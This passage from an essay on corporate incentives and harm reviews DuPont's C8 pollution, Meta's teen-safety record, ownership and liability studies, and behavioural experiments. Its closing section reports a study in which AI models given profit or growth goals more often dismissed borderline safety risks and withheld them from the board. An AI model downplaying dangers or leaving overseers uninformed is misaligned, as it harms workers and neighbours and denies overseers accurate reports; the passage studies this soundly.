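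The other checks also failed. The 1976 federal law on toxic chemicals, which DuPont had helped to shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe and relied on companies to report evidence that they were not. When tests near the plant found C8 above DuPont's limit of 1 part per billion, the company worked on revising the limit, which later rose to 150. DuPont also hired former senior EPA officials to deal with their old agency. Fear for their reputations could not have done much to restrain the 1984 directors, because 19 of the 29 had died or retired by the time the press took notice in 2003.

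Better corporate governance would have helped only up to a point. Luigi Zingales has elsewhere recommended letting shareholders vote on questions like this, but he and Roy Shapira doubt that a vote would have worked at DuPont, because managers would probably have withheld the evidence and one large shareholder had too much to lose. They think directors would find it harder to claim ignorance today, under the stricter reading of the *Caremark* duty to monitor. They also want to reward whistleblowers, because heavier penalties alone would give companies more reason to hide information.

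3M announced in 2000 that it would phase out C8, partly because an employee had reported concerns to the regulator. DuPont then started making the chemical itself. So 3M's restraint may have cost it some sales, but it did little for the people who lived near DuPont's plant. DuPont didn't stop using C8 until 2013, a year after an independent panel linked it to six diseases.

### Social media

Meta also belongs in this comparison because it builds frontier AI models. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta, then called Facebook, knew from its own research that Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. Later lawsuits produced more evidence. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a 2020 project called Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. They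 reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to a filing by American school districts, Meta ended the work and then told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee worried that staying silent would be like the tobacco industry "knowing cigs were bad" and not telling anyone.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to Fast Company, Meta's spokesman argued that people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and may feel better because they expect to. That is a serious weakness. The participants also gave up Facebook for only a week, and an average effect on Facebook users is little evidence of how Instagram affects girls. This evidence is much weaker than what the tobacco companies had, and Meta's opponents selected the documents quoted in the filing. But doubts about a first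 result are normally a reason to run a better study, especially when legislators are asking about the same question.

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over harm to young users. One dispute concerned Take a Break, a feature introduced in 2021 that reminded users to pause. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had written that more than 90% of the people who used it kept it on. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used it at one point, and Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed this. His statement was true, but it would have misled parents about how many teenagers used the feature.

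The trial also revealed an episode that resembled DuPont's workshops. In 2023 Instagram's designers prepared a presentation for Mosseri showing that content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders drew a disproportionately large teenage audience. A company lawyer told them to remove the figures to limit Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to messages quoted in Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Mosseri said he had not known about this. The concealment was incomplete, since staff could give the figures aloud and the slides linked to the full reports. Instagram's director of product design testified that the presentation led to accounts with stronger protections for teenagers. Meta introduced those accounts in 2024, after the states had sued.

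The trial ended on 26 August, in its second week, when Meta settled with almost every state. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years. Of this, $12.7 billion is firm, and the other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a lower total, probably because it leaves out a separate $1 billion agreement with Texas. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) says Meta's total includes that agreement.

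Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. They will no longer see like counts by default, and an independent auditor will report to the states on whether Meta complies. If YouTube and TikTok join, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app. Meta argues that teenagers will otherwise move to its rivals. This argument is partly self-serving, but it fits the theory that a careful company gives up less when its competitors face the same rule.

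Meta's algorithmically personalised feed remains the default, as Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) points out, and the money goes to state governments, which have no binding obligation to spend it on young people. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Spread evenly, the firm part of the settlement would cost Meta a little over two days' revenue a year. Its shares rose about 1% on the day of the deal. Investors may simply have been relieved, since NPR reports an early estimate of possible penalties as high as $1.4 trillion, roughly what the whole company was worth.

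We can't say whether Meta's conduct was profitable without knowing how much revenue it would have lost by protecting teenagers better. But Meta faced consequences much sooner than DuPont did. It ran Project Mercury in 2020 and settled six years later, so the managers involved have had less time to retire. The delay has also eroded much less of the penalty's value.

### When companies held back

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if the evidence showed a threat to health, and then spent about a decade opposing regulation. In 1986 it supported international limits, and the next year governments agreed on limits in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chief executive,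 Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer had already thinned, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, which the treaty did not yet require.

This probably cost DuPont little. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and it was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes, which customers would not buy in large amounts while cheap CFCs were legal. A treaty also stopped foreign rivals from undercutting it. Even so, the company kept its promise, and the world benefited.

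DuPont was emitting C8 throughout this period. Shapira and Zingales note that an obituary later remembered Heckert as an environmental visionary. In the same years, DuPont's managers gave up one dangerous chemical and increased production of another, so differences in corporate character are unlikely to explain the two decisions. University and government scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer without DuPont's help, but few people outside DuPont and 3M knew that C8 existed.

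In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other car makers use the patent for free. The design has saved a very large number of lives. The licence fees Volvo gave up may have been small, because many manufacturers showed little interest in belts until governments required them. In return, Volvo gained a reputation for safety that helped sell its cars for decades. Sharing a valuable invention is also an easier test for a company than withdrawing a profitable product.

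The pharmacy chain CVS did withdraw one. In 2014 it stopped selling cigarettes, which it expected to cost about $2 billion a year in sales. That was a real sacrifice, but it was less than 2% of revenue, and CVS was trying to win business from hospitals and insurers as a healthcare company. Johnson & Johnson spent about $100 million in 1982 on recalling Tylenol, a painkiller, after somebody put cyanide in capsules and killed seven people in the Chicago area. The brand recovered within about a year. Yet Shapira and Zingales also cite research on how the same company hid information about asbestos in its talc. (Johnson & Johnson denies that its talc contained asbestos.)

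Their explanation of when reputation works fits both parts of that record. Reputation deters companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, as with the poisoned Tylenol capsules, and fails when harm is delayed, dispersed and uncertain, as with C8. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is closer to the Tylenol case, if someone discovers who was responsible. A small chance of catastrophe is closer to C8, because a company can take that risk for years without any identifiable victim.

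None of these companies gave up a large part of its profits to protect strangers when nobody outside was watching, but these cases don't show that no company ever does.

### What never reaches court

A company that abandons a dangerous product early produces no victims, no lawsuit and usually no headlines, so its files stay closed. Suppose that 1,000 companies each discover that a product is dangerous, and that lawsuits open the files of a fifth of those that keep selling it and none of those that stop. Historians will find 20 shocking archives if 100 companies keep selling, and 180 if 900 do. Every open archive will be damning in both cases, so the proportion that show bad behaviour doesn't indicate how common such behaviour is. The number of open archives would be informative, but only if historians knew how often misconduct comes to light.

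The bias also works in the other direction, because some misconduct stays hidden. If DuPont had put less C8 in the landfill beside the farmers' land, their cattle might have lived and the company's files might still be closed. Restraint that helps a brand, like Volvo's, gets far more publicity than restraint that only costs money, so the public examples may make restraint look more self-interested than it generally is.

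Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its wealth and good name should have made serious misconduct unlikely. This one case is enough to refute the view that courts, regulators and reputation always make grave pollution unprofitable. It also shows how pollution can stay profitable, through delay, control of the evidence and rules that presume safety. But they make no claim about how often companies behave as DuPont did, and adding tobacco, lead and Meta to the list is not enough to estimate that.

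In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks they had previously withheld. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. That is the nearest thing to a count in these cases. Withholding evidence was evidently common in the industry, although it is unclear from the total how many reports concerned serious harm.

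## Statistical comparisons: do owners and incentives change how much harm is done?

Regulators record pollution and injuries at thousands of companies, most of which have never had to disclose their files in court. Economists can use these records to estimate how much harm companies do under different owners and pressures.

Nobody assigns owners to companies at random, so if unlisted companies pollute less than listed ones, their owners may be more careful, or they may own cleaner businesses. Economists can adjust for differences they have measured, such as size and industry, but not for those they haven't. The most convincing studies therefore use an outside event, such as a court ruling, that changed incentives at some companies but not at similar ones.

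### Listed and unlisted companies

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) matched 2,345 American companies to EPA records for 2007 to 2016. Listed companies in the EPA's main greenhouse gas programme emitted an average of 4.3 million tonnes a year. Independent companies, the paper's term for unlisted companies not owned by a private equity firm, emitted an average of 2.3 million tonnes, but they emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed companies did.

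Neither comparison is fair, because the independent companies had lower revenue and were more concentrated in heavily polluting industries. Shive and Forster adjusted for industry, state, year, size, debt and physical plant. After these adjustments, independent companies emitted about 33% less than listed ones. They were also less likely to incur EPA penalties, although this result weakened when each independent company was compared with one similar listed company. Companies owned by private equity firms polluted about as much as listed ones.

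The main weakness is that the independent companies were unusual and made up only about 5% of the sample. Among unlisted energy companies, customer-owned cooperatives were the most common form. Part of the 33% gap may therefore reflect differences between cooperatives and investor-owned companies, which makes it weaker evidence about founder-controlled companies.

Theorists also disagree about which way the gap should go. Hart and Zingales expect shareholders with tiny stakes to feel little responsibility for what a company does. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts the opposite, because a small shareholder gives up little profit when the company spends money on cleaner production but enjoys the same clean air as a large one. By that reasoning, an Anthropic co-founder with a $20 billion stake has more to lose from an expensive precaution than somebody with ten shares. Among listed companies,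 Shive and Forster found lower emissions where mutual funds owned more of the shares and where boards were larger, and higher emissions where the share price reacted more strongly to earnings news.

### Private equity, injuries and deaths

Private equity firms buy whole companies with investors' money and a good deal of debt, and usually aim to sell them a few years later. They pay managers well for raising the sale price. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after buyouts, though one might expect these incentives to hurt workers. The paper compares 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Between the four years before a buyout and the four years after it, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers relative to the comparison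 group, a drop of 11 to 15%.

Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations after buyouts. This makes it less likely that the new owners were just hiding accidents, which they could have done because employers keep these injury records themselves. The owners seem to have gained from the improvement, since companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, typically the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Injuries fell most at companies that many stock analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. Relief from short-term market pressure may explain some of the improvement, though Cohn and colleagues call this speculative. Private equity firms may also choose to buy companies whose problems are easy to fix.

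The results for nursing homes are much worse. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 American homes that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. It used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, and counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it. After the buyouts, the death rate in these homes rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to other for-profit homes.

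That figure is probably too low, because the homes took in healthier patients after a buyout. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, so distance splits patients between the two kinds of owner roughly at random. On this comparison, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11%, or between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated a total of 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years.

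Nursing assistants, who provide most of the hands-on care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The distance method accounts for which patients go to which home, but only partly for which homes private equity firms buy. Several smaller studies had found little or no decline in quality. All the homes were for-profit, so the study measures what happens when owners pursue profit harder and cannot show whether charities do better.

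Who pays for the harm likely explains why the same kind of owner makes factories safer and nursing homes deadlier. Injuries cost an employer money through fines and lost work, and a buyer can check a company's safety record before making an offer. Nursing homes get about 75% of their revenue from the government, and their patients are often too ill to judge the care or move elsewhere. An owner who wants profit will therefore prevent injuries that cost him money, but may tolerate patient deaths if they don't reduce his profit. AI is closer to nursing homes, because customers cannot judge how dangerous a model is to other people.

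### Public owners

State ownership does not reliably reduce harm either. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared government-owned and private facilities subject to the same environmental rules. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, adjusting for size, location and the income of the surrounding population.

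Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules in a given year, and 20% more likely to commit serious violations. Violations are uncommon, so each gap is only about one percentage point. The air result was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of regulated facility. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones, and 29% more failures to test their water properly or report the results.

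Their explanation is again about incentives. A public agency often has to persuade politicians to pay for new equipment, and regulators hesitate to punish other officials. When a public plant or hospital broke air pollution rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine it than a private one. If regulators are also slower to record violations by public bodies, the true gap is larger. But the study doesn't show that the profit motive makes facilities obey the law. Fewer than a third of American hospitals operate for profit, so many of the private hospitals were probably charities.

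### Pressure and liability

Comparisons within one type of ownership avoid some of these problems. Stock analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's share price may drop sharply if its profits fall even slightly short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies that met or barely beat their forecasts, since their managers had probably been straining to reach the target. The sample contained 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to Metroforensics (2017).

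OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Among the companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts, injuries were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and at those whose employees had produced more. The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

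This is still a correlation. An unexpectedly busy period could both cause more accidents and lift a struggling company just over its forecast. By contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak. The two findings are compatible if analysts generally discourage carelessness but managers are tempted to cut corners when a forecast is just within reach.

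The best evidence about liability comes from a 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of about $43 million for the worst ones. When a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some regions had made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. This gave parents new protection in those regions and changed little in others, where courts already applied a narrow rule.

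*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to study the subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies. It compared plants in the two groups of regions, including plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5 to 9% relative to the others, and made 15 to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not change detectably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution.

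The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were least able to pay and in those whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this pattern, which also fits the earlier calculation that a struggling company will take bigger risks than a thriving one. The main weakness is the emissions data, which plants estimate and report themselves. Shive and Forster avoided this EPA inventory because they considered it unreliable. But plants in both groups of regions reported in the same way, so bad estimates would not obviously cause a gap to open after the ruling.

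Akey and Appel also found that the increase came from companies whose executives stood to gain most from volatile share prices. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) examines decisions that regulators find hard to observe, such as how aggressively a drug company markets opioids. According to Altiorem's summary, the paper shows that when monitoring managers is expensive, owners rely more on pay for performance, which can encourage managers to choose practices that harm society. Safety decisions at a frontier AI company are also hard to monitor, and its staff often hold a lot of stock.

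### Whether pledges change conduct

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation, in which 181 chief executives declared "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". Since 1997 the association had held that corporations exist mainly to serve shareholders. If such declarations reveal or change how companies behave, the signatories should have treated workers and the environment better than similar companies did, or at least begun to after signing.

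Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked this against federal penalties. They compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other companies, weighted so that the group resembled the signatories in size, industry and other respects. In 2018 and 2020 the signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation in a given year. They also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue and spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying. Their record of violations did not improve relative to the other companies' after they signed.

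The period is short, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Very large companies also have more sites where inspectors can find something wrong, and weighting may not fully correct for this. The lack of improvement is more convincing than the 21-point gap, because each signatory's size changed little between the two years.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the signatories. Signatories had higher environmental and social ratings from the data company Refinitiv, and some of these ratings rose further after 2019. They were also slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found high ratings, but argue that these mostly reflect how much a company discloses. A record of broken laws is a better measure of dangerous conduct, even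 though it misses legal or undetected harm. The withdrawals from Russia are stronger evidence than the ratings, but the difference was small, and customers may have pressed well-known companies harder to leave.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that chief executives almost never asked their boards for approval before signing the statement, according to Raghunandan and Rajgopal. That would be strange if the statement had required a change of strategy. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed signatories' governance documents and found that most still put shareholders first. They conclude that the statement was mostly public relations.

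A public benefit corporation (PBC) makes a stronger promise by putting its purpose in its charter. But there is little evidence on whether PBCs do less harm. Few are publicly listed, and founders who care about a mission are more likely to choose the form, so a good record might reflect the founders more than the law. Jens Dammann points out in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) that a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary company through a simple charter amendment, and that it may abandon its social goals under pressure from investors even without one.

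### From common harms to catastrophes

All these studies depend on harm being common. At a company with 10,000 workers, the difference Caskey and Ozel found is about 417 injuries a year instead of 370, and across hundreds of companies researchers can distinguish a gap that size from chance. They can't make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Suppose that five companies have each built frontier models for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 25 company-years. If each company's annual risk is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

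(1 − *p*)^25.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, the record would rule out only risks above 11% a year. In the earlier example, a launch stopped being worthwhile for society at a risk of 0.2%. Ruling out an annual risk that high would take about 1,500 company-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years for five companies. The models would have changed radically long before then, and it would take even longer to tell whether one kind of owner was safer than another.

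A company's record on common harms is also a poor substitute for evidence about its risk of disaster. The injuries in Cohn and colleagues' data were mostly everyday ones, such as sprains, bruises and cuts, and preventing explosions takes different precautions from preventing those. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

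Companies also have less incentive to prevent rare disasters than common accidents. Managers learn from common accidents because the company has to pay for them repeatedly, but a company that takes a small chance of disaster usually just saves money. If the disaster happens, the company may be unable to pay for the damage. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura for cleaning up pollution. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of the money.

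Akey and Appel's study is the most relevant to tail risk because it concerns harm that a company may never have to pay for. It supports the prediction that weaker liability leads to less prevention, although we can't infer from a 5 to 9% rise in toxic waste how much more catastrophic risk an AI company would accept. The evidence on ownership is much less consistent. Private equity ownership was associated with fewer injuries but more nursing-home deaths, and public owners broke environmental rules slightly more often than private ones. These results give little reason to expect that delisting or nationalising an AI company would by itself make it more careful. There is better support for making parent companies pay for the damage their subsidiaries do, and for protecting safety budgets from managers trying to meet a profit forecast.

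## Experiments: people and AI systems told to pursue profit

DuPont's executives chose to keep polluting, but nobody can tell from their memos whether they would have chosen differently with a goal other than profit. An experiment can directly test whether a different goal changes decisions. Researchers give every participant the same facts, change only the goal or the role, and randomly assign the versions. If the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the goal or role is the cause, which archives can rarely establish. But no careers or billions of dollars depend on the participants' answers, as they do in a boardroom.

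### Boards and directors

In 1969 American regulators planned to ban Panalba, an antibiotic sold by the drug company Upjohn. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), J. Scott Armstrong turned the case into a role-play. Small groups, mostly of management students, played Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to decide what to do. They read that each year Panalba brought in about $18 million and caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths. They also read that rivals sold substitutes that worked just as well, cost about the same and had no serious side effects.

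The board could recall the drug immediately, stop making it but sell the remaining stock, stop advertising it but supply doctors who asked for it, keep selling it until the ban, or keep selling it while using lawyers and political contacts to block the ban. Armstrong made up cost estimates for each option. A recall would cost shareholders $20 million and customers nothing. Blocking the ban would cost shareholders $4 million and customers $33.8 million in deaths and illness.

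| Instruction to the board | Groups | Tried to block the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about whom to serve | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Maximise profit for shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Consider customers, employees and other stakeholders too | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| None, but stakeholders have seats on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Telling boards to maximise profit made no difference, because they already did so without being told. Yet before the exercise, 76% of the 268 participants Armstrong asked said that as managers they would serve all stakeholders. In a separate questionnaire, 97% of 71 people called Upjohn's attempt to block the ban irresponsible, and 2% said they would have done the same.

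The boards in the last two rows also saw the losses each option would cause customers and employees, while the profit-maximising boards saw only the losses to shareholders. Armstrong therefore gave some boards the full figures without any instruction about stakeholders. They were, if anything, slightly more likely to fight the ban. He concluded that neither the figures nor the new role worked alone. If he is right, the law on public benefit corporations is not enough, because it requires directors to consider other people but doesn't ensure that they learn how much harm the company does.

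The exercise probably exaggerated how badly boards behave. The president's notes mentioned a judge who might block the ban, three of the seven members started out in favour of Panalba, and the background paper said bad publicity would hardly hurt the company. But boards with the same seven members behaved much better when they had the stakeholder instruction and the full figures, so these nudges can't explain the difference. The real Upjohn also got a judge to issue an injunction against the regulator, and it sold Panalba in the United States until March 1970.

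Experienced directors gave similar answers. Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, presented two cases to 34 directors of very large American companies. Half, chosen at random, answered as directors of a listed company and half as partners in a private partnership. In one case, a factory released two equally dangerous chemicals, but regulators had limited only one. Cutting emissions of the other would reduce profits every year. Two of the 17 answering as directors voted for the cut, compared with 14 of the 17 answering as partners.

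In the other case, a legal loophole allowed the company to cut down an ancient forest at a profit. One director and seven partners voted to keep the trees. This result is less certain, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Every participant recognised the ethical problem. Nearly all those answering as directors said their duty was to shareholders, and most found the conflict upsetting. They overestimated what the law demands, since a judge would very probably not have overturned a decision to cut the emissions. Only one director voted against profit in both cases. He argued that the profit estimates were probably wrong because they left out the long-term cost of harming people, which is the kind of reason that courts accept.

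Rose attributes the gap between directors and partners to this belief about the law, but the two roles differ in other ways. A partner spends his own money on cleaner production, while a director spends other people's, which was Milton Friedman's objection. Partners also lack limited liability, so they have to cover the partnership's losses themselves. But nobody in the partner role mentioned liability, and their votes matched their stated views on what companies owe society, which counts against these explanations. Some may have wanted to look good, since only eight of the 17 expected other partners to cut the emissions, but only one of the 17 in the director role expected other directors to do so.

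Sven Fischer and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with a duty to stakeholders modelled on German company law. They found that the duty could not overcome material incentives, and that it did not make participants more considerate even when they had no financial reason to ignore other people. The students who played directors in Armstrong's experiment gained nothing from selling Panalba, so his results probably overstate how much a new duty would change the behaviour of executives with large shareholdings.

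### Markets and competition

Buying and selling might make people care less about strangers even if nobody tells them to pursue profit. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested this by offering people money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them all. Some people decided alone whether to take €10 and let the mouse die. In the market version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. According to *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020), 46% of the people who decided alone took the money, while 72% of sellers in the market version accepted €10 or less.

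Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral values, but the people deciding alone chose only once, while the traders had ten rounds, and a seller who accepted €10 or less in any round counted towards the 72%. Bartling and colleagues separated the effect of trading from that of repetition. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity that pays for leprosy surgery in India. The table gives the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

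| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Trading | 42% | 75% |

Repetition made a large difference, but trading had no statistically significant effect. The effect of repetition is partly arithmetic, because someone with ten chances to give in is more likely to do so at least once. But the share who gave in was also higher, at 57%, when Bartling and colleagues judged each person by their typical round. Many participants were as strict as anybody in some rounds but gave in during others.

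Frontier AI companies also face the same choice each time they have a new model to release. Even a company that is usually strict could cause a disaster with one lapse. The comparison isn't exact, because participants knew that only one randomly chosen round would count, which lowered the stakes of each lapse.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, had already argued that the mouse experiment supports the opposite of its stated conclusion. Such disagreements are hard to settle with one more experiment, since a different design may give a different answer. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could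 win a bonus by claiming more than a rival. In another, they competed at a task and then decided how much money to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The results varied widely between designs. Seven or eight, depending on the method of analysis, gave some evidence that competition worsens behaviour, two gave some evidence that it improves behaviour, and the rest were inconclusive. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher showed no clear average effect.

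Participants competed online against strangers, usually for small sums, so the effect could be larger in an industry where the winner may earn billions. The small average effect is not evidence against the race models, because those models do not depend on competition changing anyone's values.

### AI systems with business goals

Companies now delegate some decisions to AI models. They often describe their aims in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before it starts work. Experiments on AI models can be more realistic than role-plays with students, because researchers can test the same model that a company uses.

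Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested eight models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each model acted as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products, read one internal document and reported to the board and the finance chief. One document showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below a reporting threshold. In another, seven of twelve near-accidents had happened on the shift with the fewest working hours, which the manager attributed to that shift being good at reporting them. The last document concerned a bathroom cleaner on the boundary between two hazard classes, and the company's expert favoured the milder one.

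Some models received no goal. Others were told that their main objective was to maximise the company's profitability, and that they should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks. In 3,600 trials, which also included a second wording of the profit goal, this instruction raised the share of cases in which a model accepted the reassurance and took no action by 6.8 percentage points. It cut the share in which the model recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%.

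The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the profit goal. But models with the goal used it to dismiss the risk in 36% of cases, while models without it used financial arguments that way in 24%. Models with the goal also rated the same danger as less severe. Some may have taken "severity" to mean the effect on the business, so whether they recommended telling the board is the more reliable measure.

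The instruction combined a profit goal with a warning against needless escalation, and the warning alone might have caused the effect. To check this, So removed the warning and compared several goals on four of the models.

| Main goal in the instruction | Change in the share of risks dismissed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Growth | +9.7 |
| Efficiency | +9.7 |
| Profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
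| Stakeholders' interests | +6.4 |
| Profit and safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

Giving the models a safety goal barely changed their judgments, so having a goal does not by itself explain the shift. Surprisingly, the safety goal did not make the models more cautious, perhaps because every prompt already contained company policies about reporting safety trends.

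The comparison also weakens the case against shareholder value in particular. Telling the AI models to pursue growth or efficiency had at least as much effect as telling them to pursue profit. Telling them to serve stakeholders' interests had nearly as much, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. A company could therefore replace "profit" with a more attractive word in its prompts and keep the bias. Armstrong also found that a stakeholder instruction had little effect unless the board had figures for the harm, and the AI models had no estimate of how much an accident would harm the workers.

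The effect appears only in borderline cases, where the evidence could support either answer, so the experiment used those. When a document describes an obvious emergency, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model alerts the board whatever its goal. When the reassurance is persuasive, as it was for the bathroom cleaner, most models accept it regardless of their goal. Many safety decisions at a frontier AI company are also borderline, such as deciding whether a model's odd behaviour in a test was a fluke or a warning.

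Borderline cases have no agreed right answer, so the shift doesn't prove that the models made mistakes. It could also be obedience, since a model told that profit is the main objective is arguably doing what the company asked when it gives profit more weight. In reply, So argues that companies would not want their safety warnings dismissed, and that the instruction told the models not to miss serious risks. The distinction hardly matters for workers and neighbours, because the board hears about fewer dangers in either case.

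The size of the effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often with the profit goal, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 barely changed. Because only eight models were tested and they differed so much, the average is a poor guide to any other model, and the companies' best current models are much more capable than the ones tested. In a small preliminary test, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. Developers can therefore probably train or configure a model to resist the bias, but a company that uses the model will not know whether this has worked unless somebody tests it.

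Real assistants also read many documents and have more context than one page. A second experiment, with 1,800 trials in five other industries, found an average shift of 12 points, so the result is less likely to depend on the three original documents.

The bias could keep warnings from a board without anyone intending it. One ordinary sentence in a prompt might be enough, even if nobody ordered the removal of figures the way Meta's lawyer did. Directors who had set up regular safety reports, as the *Caremark* duty requires, would have no obvious way to notice what was missing.

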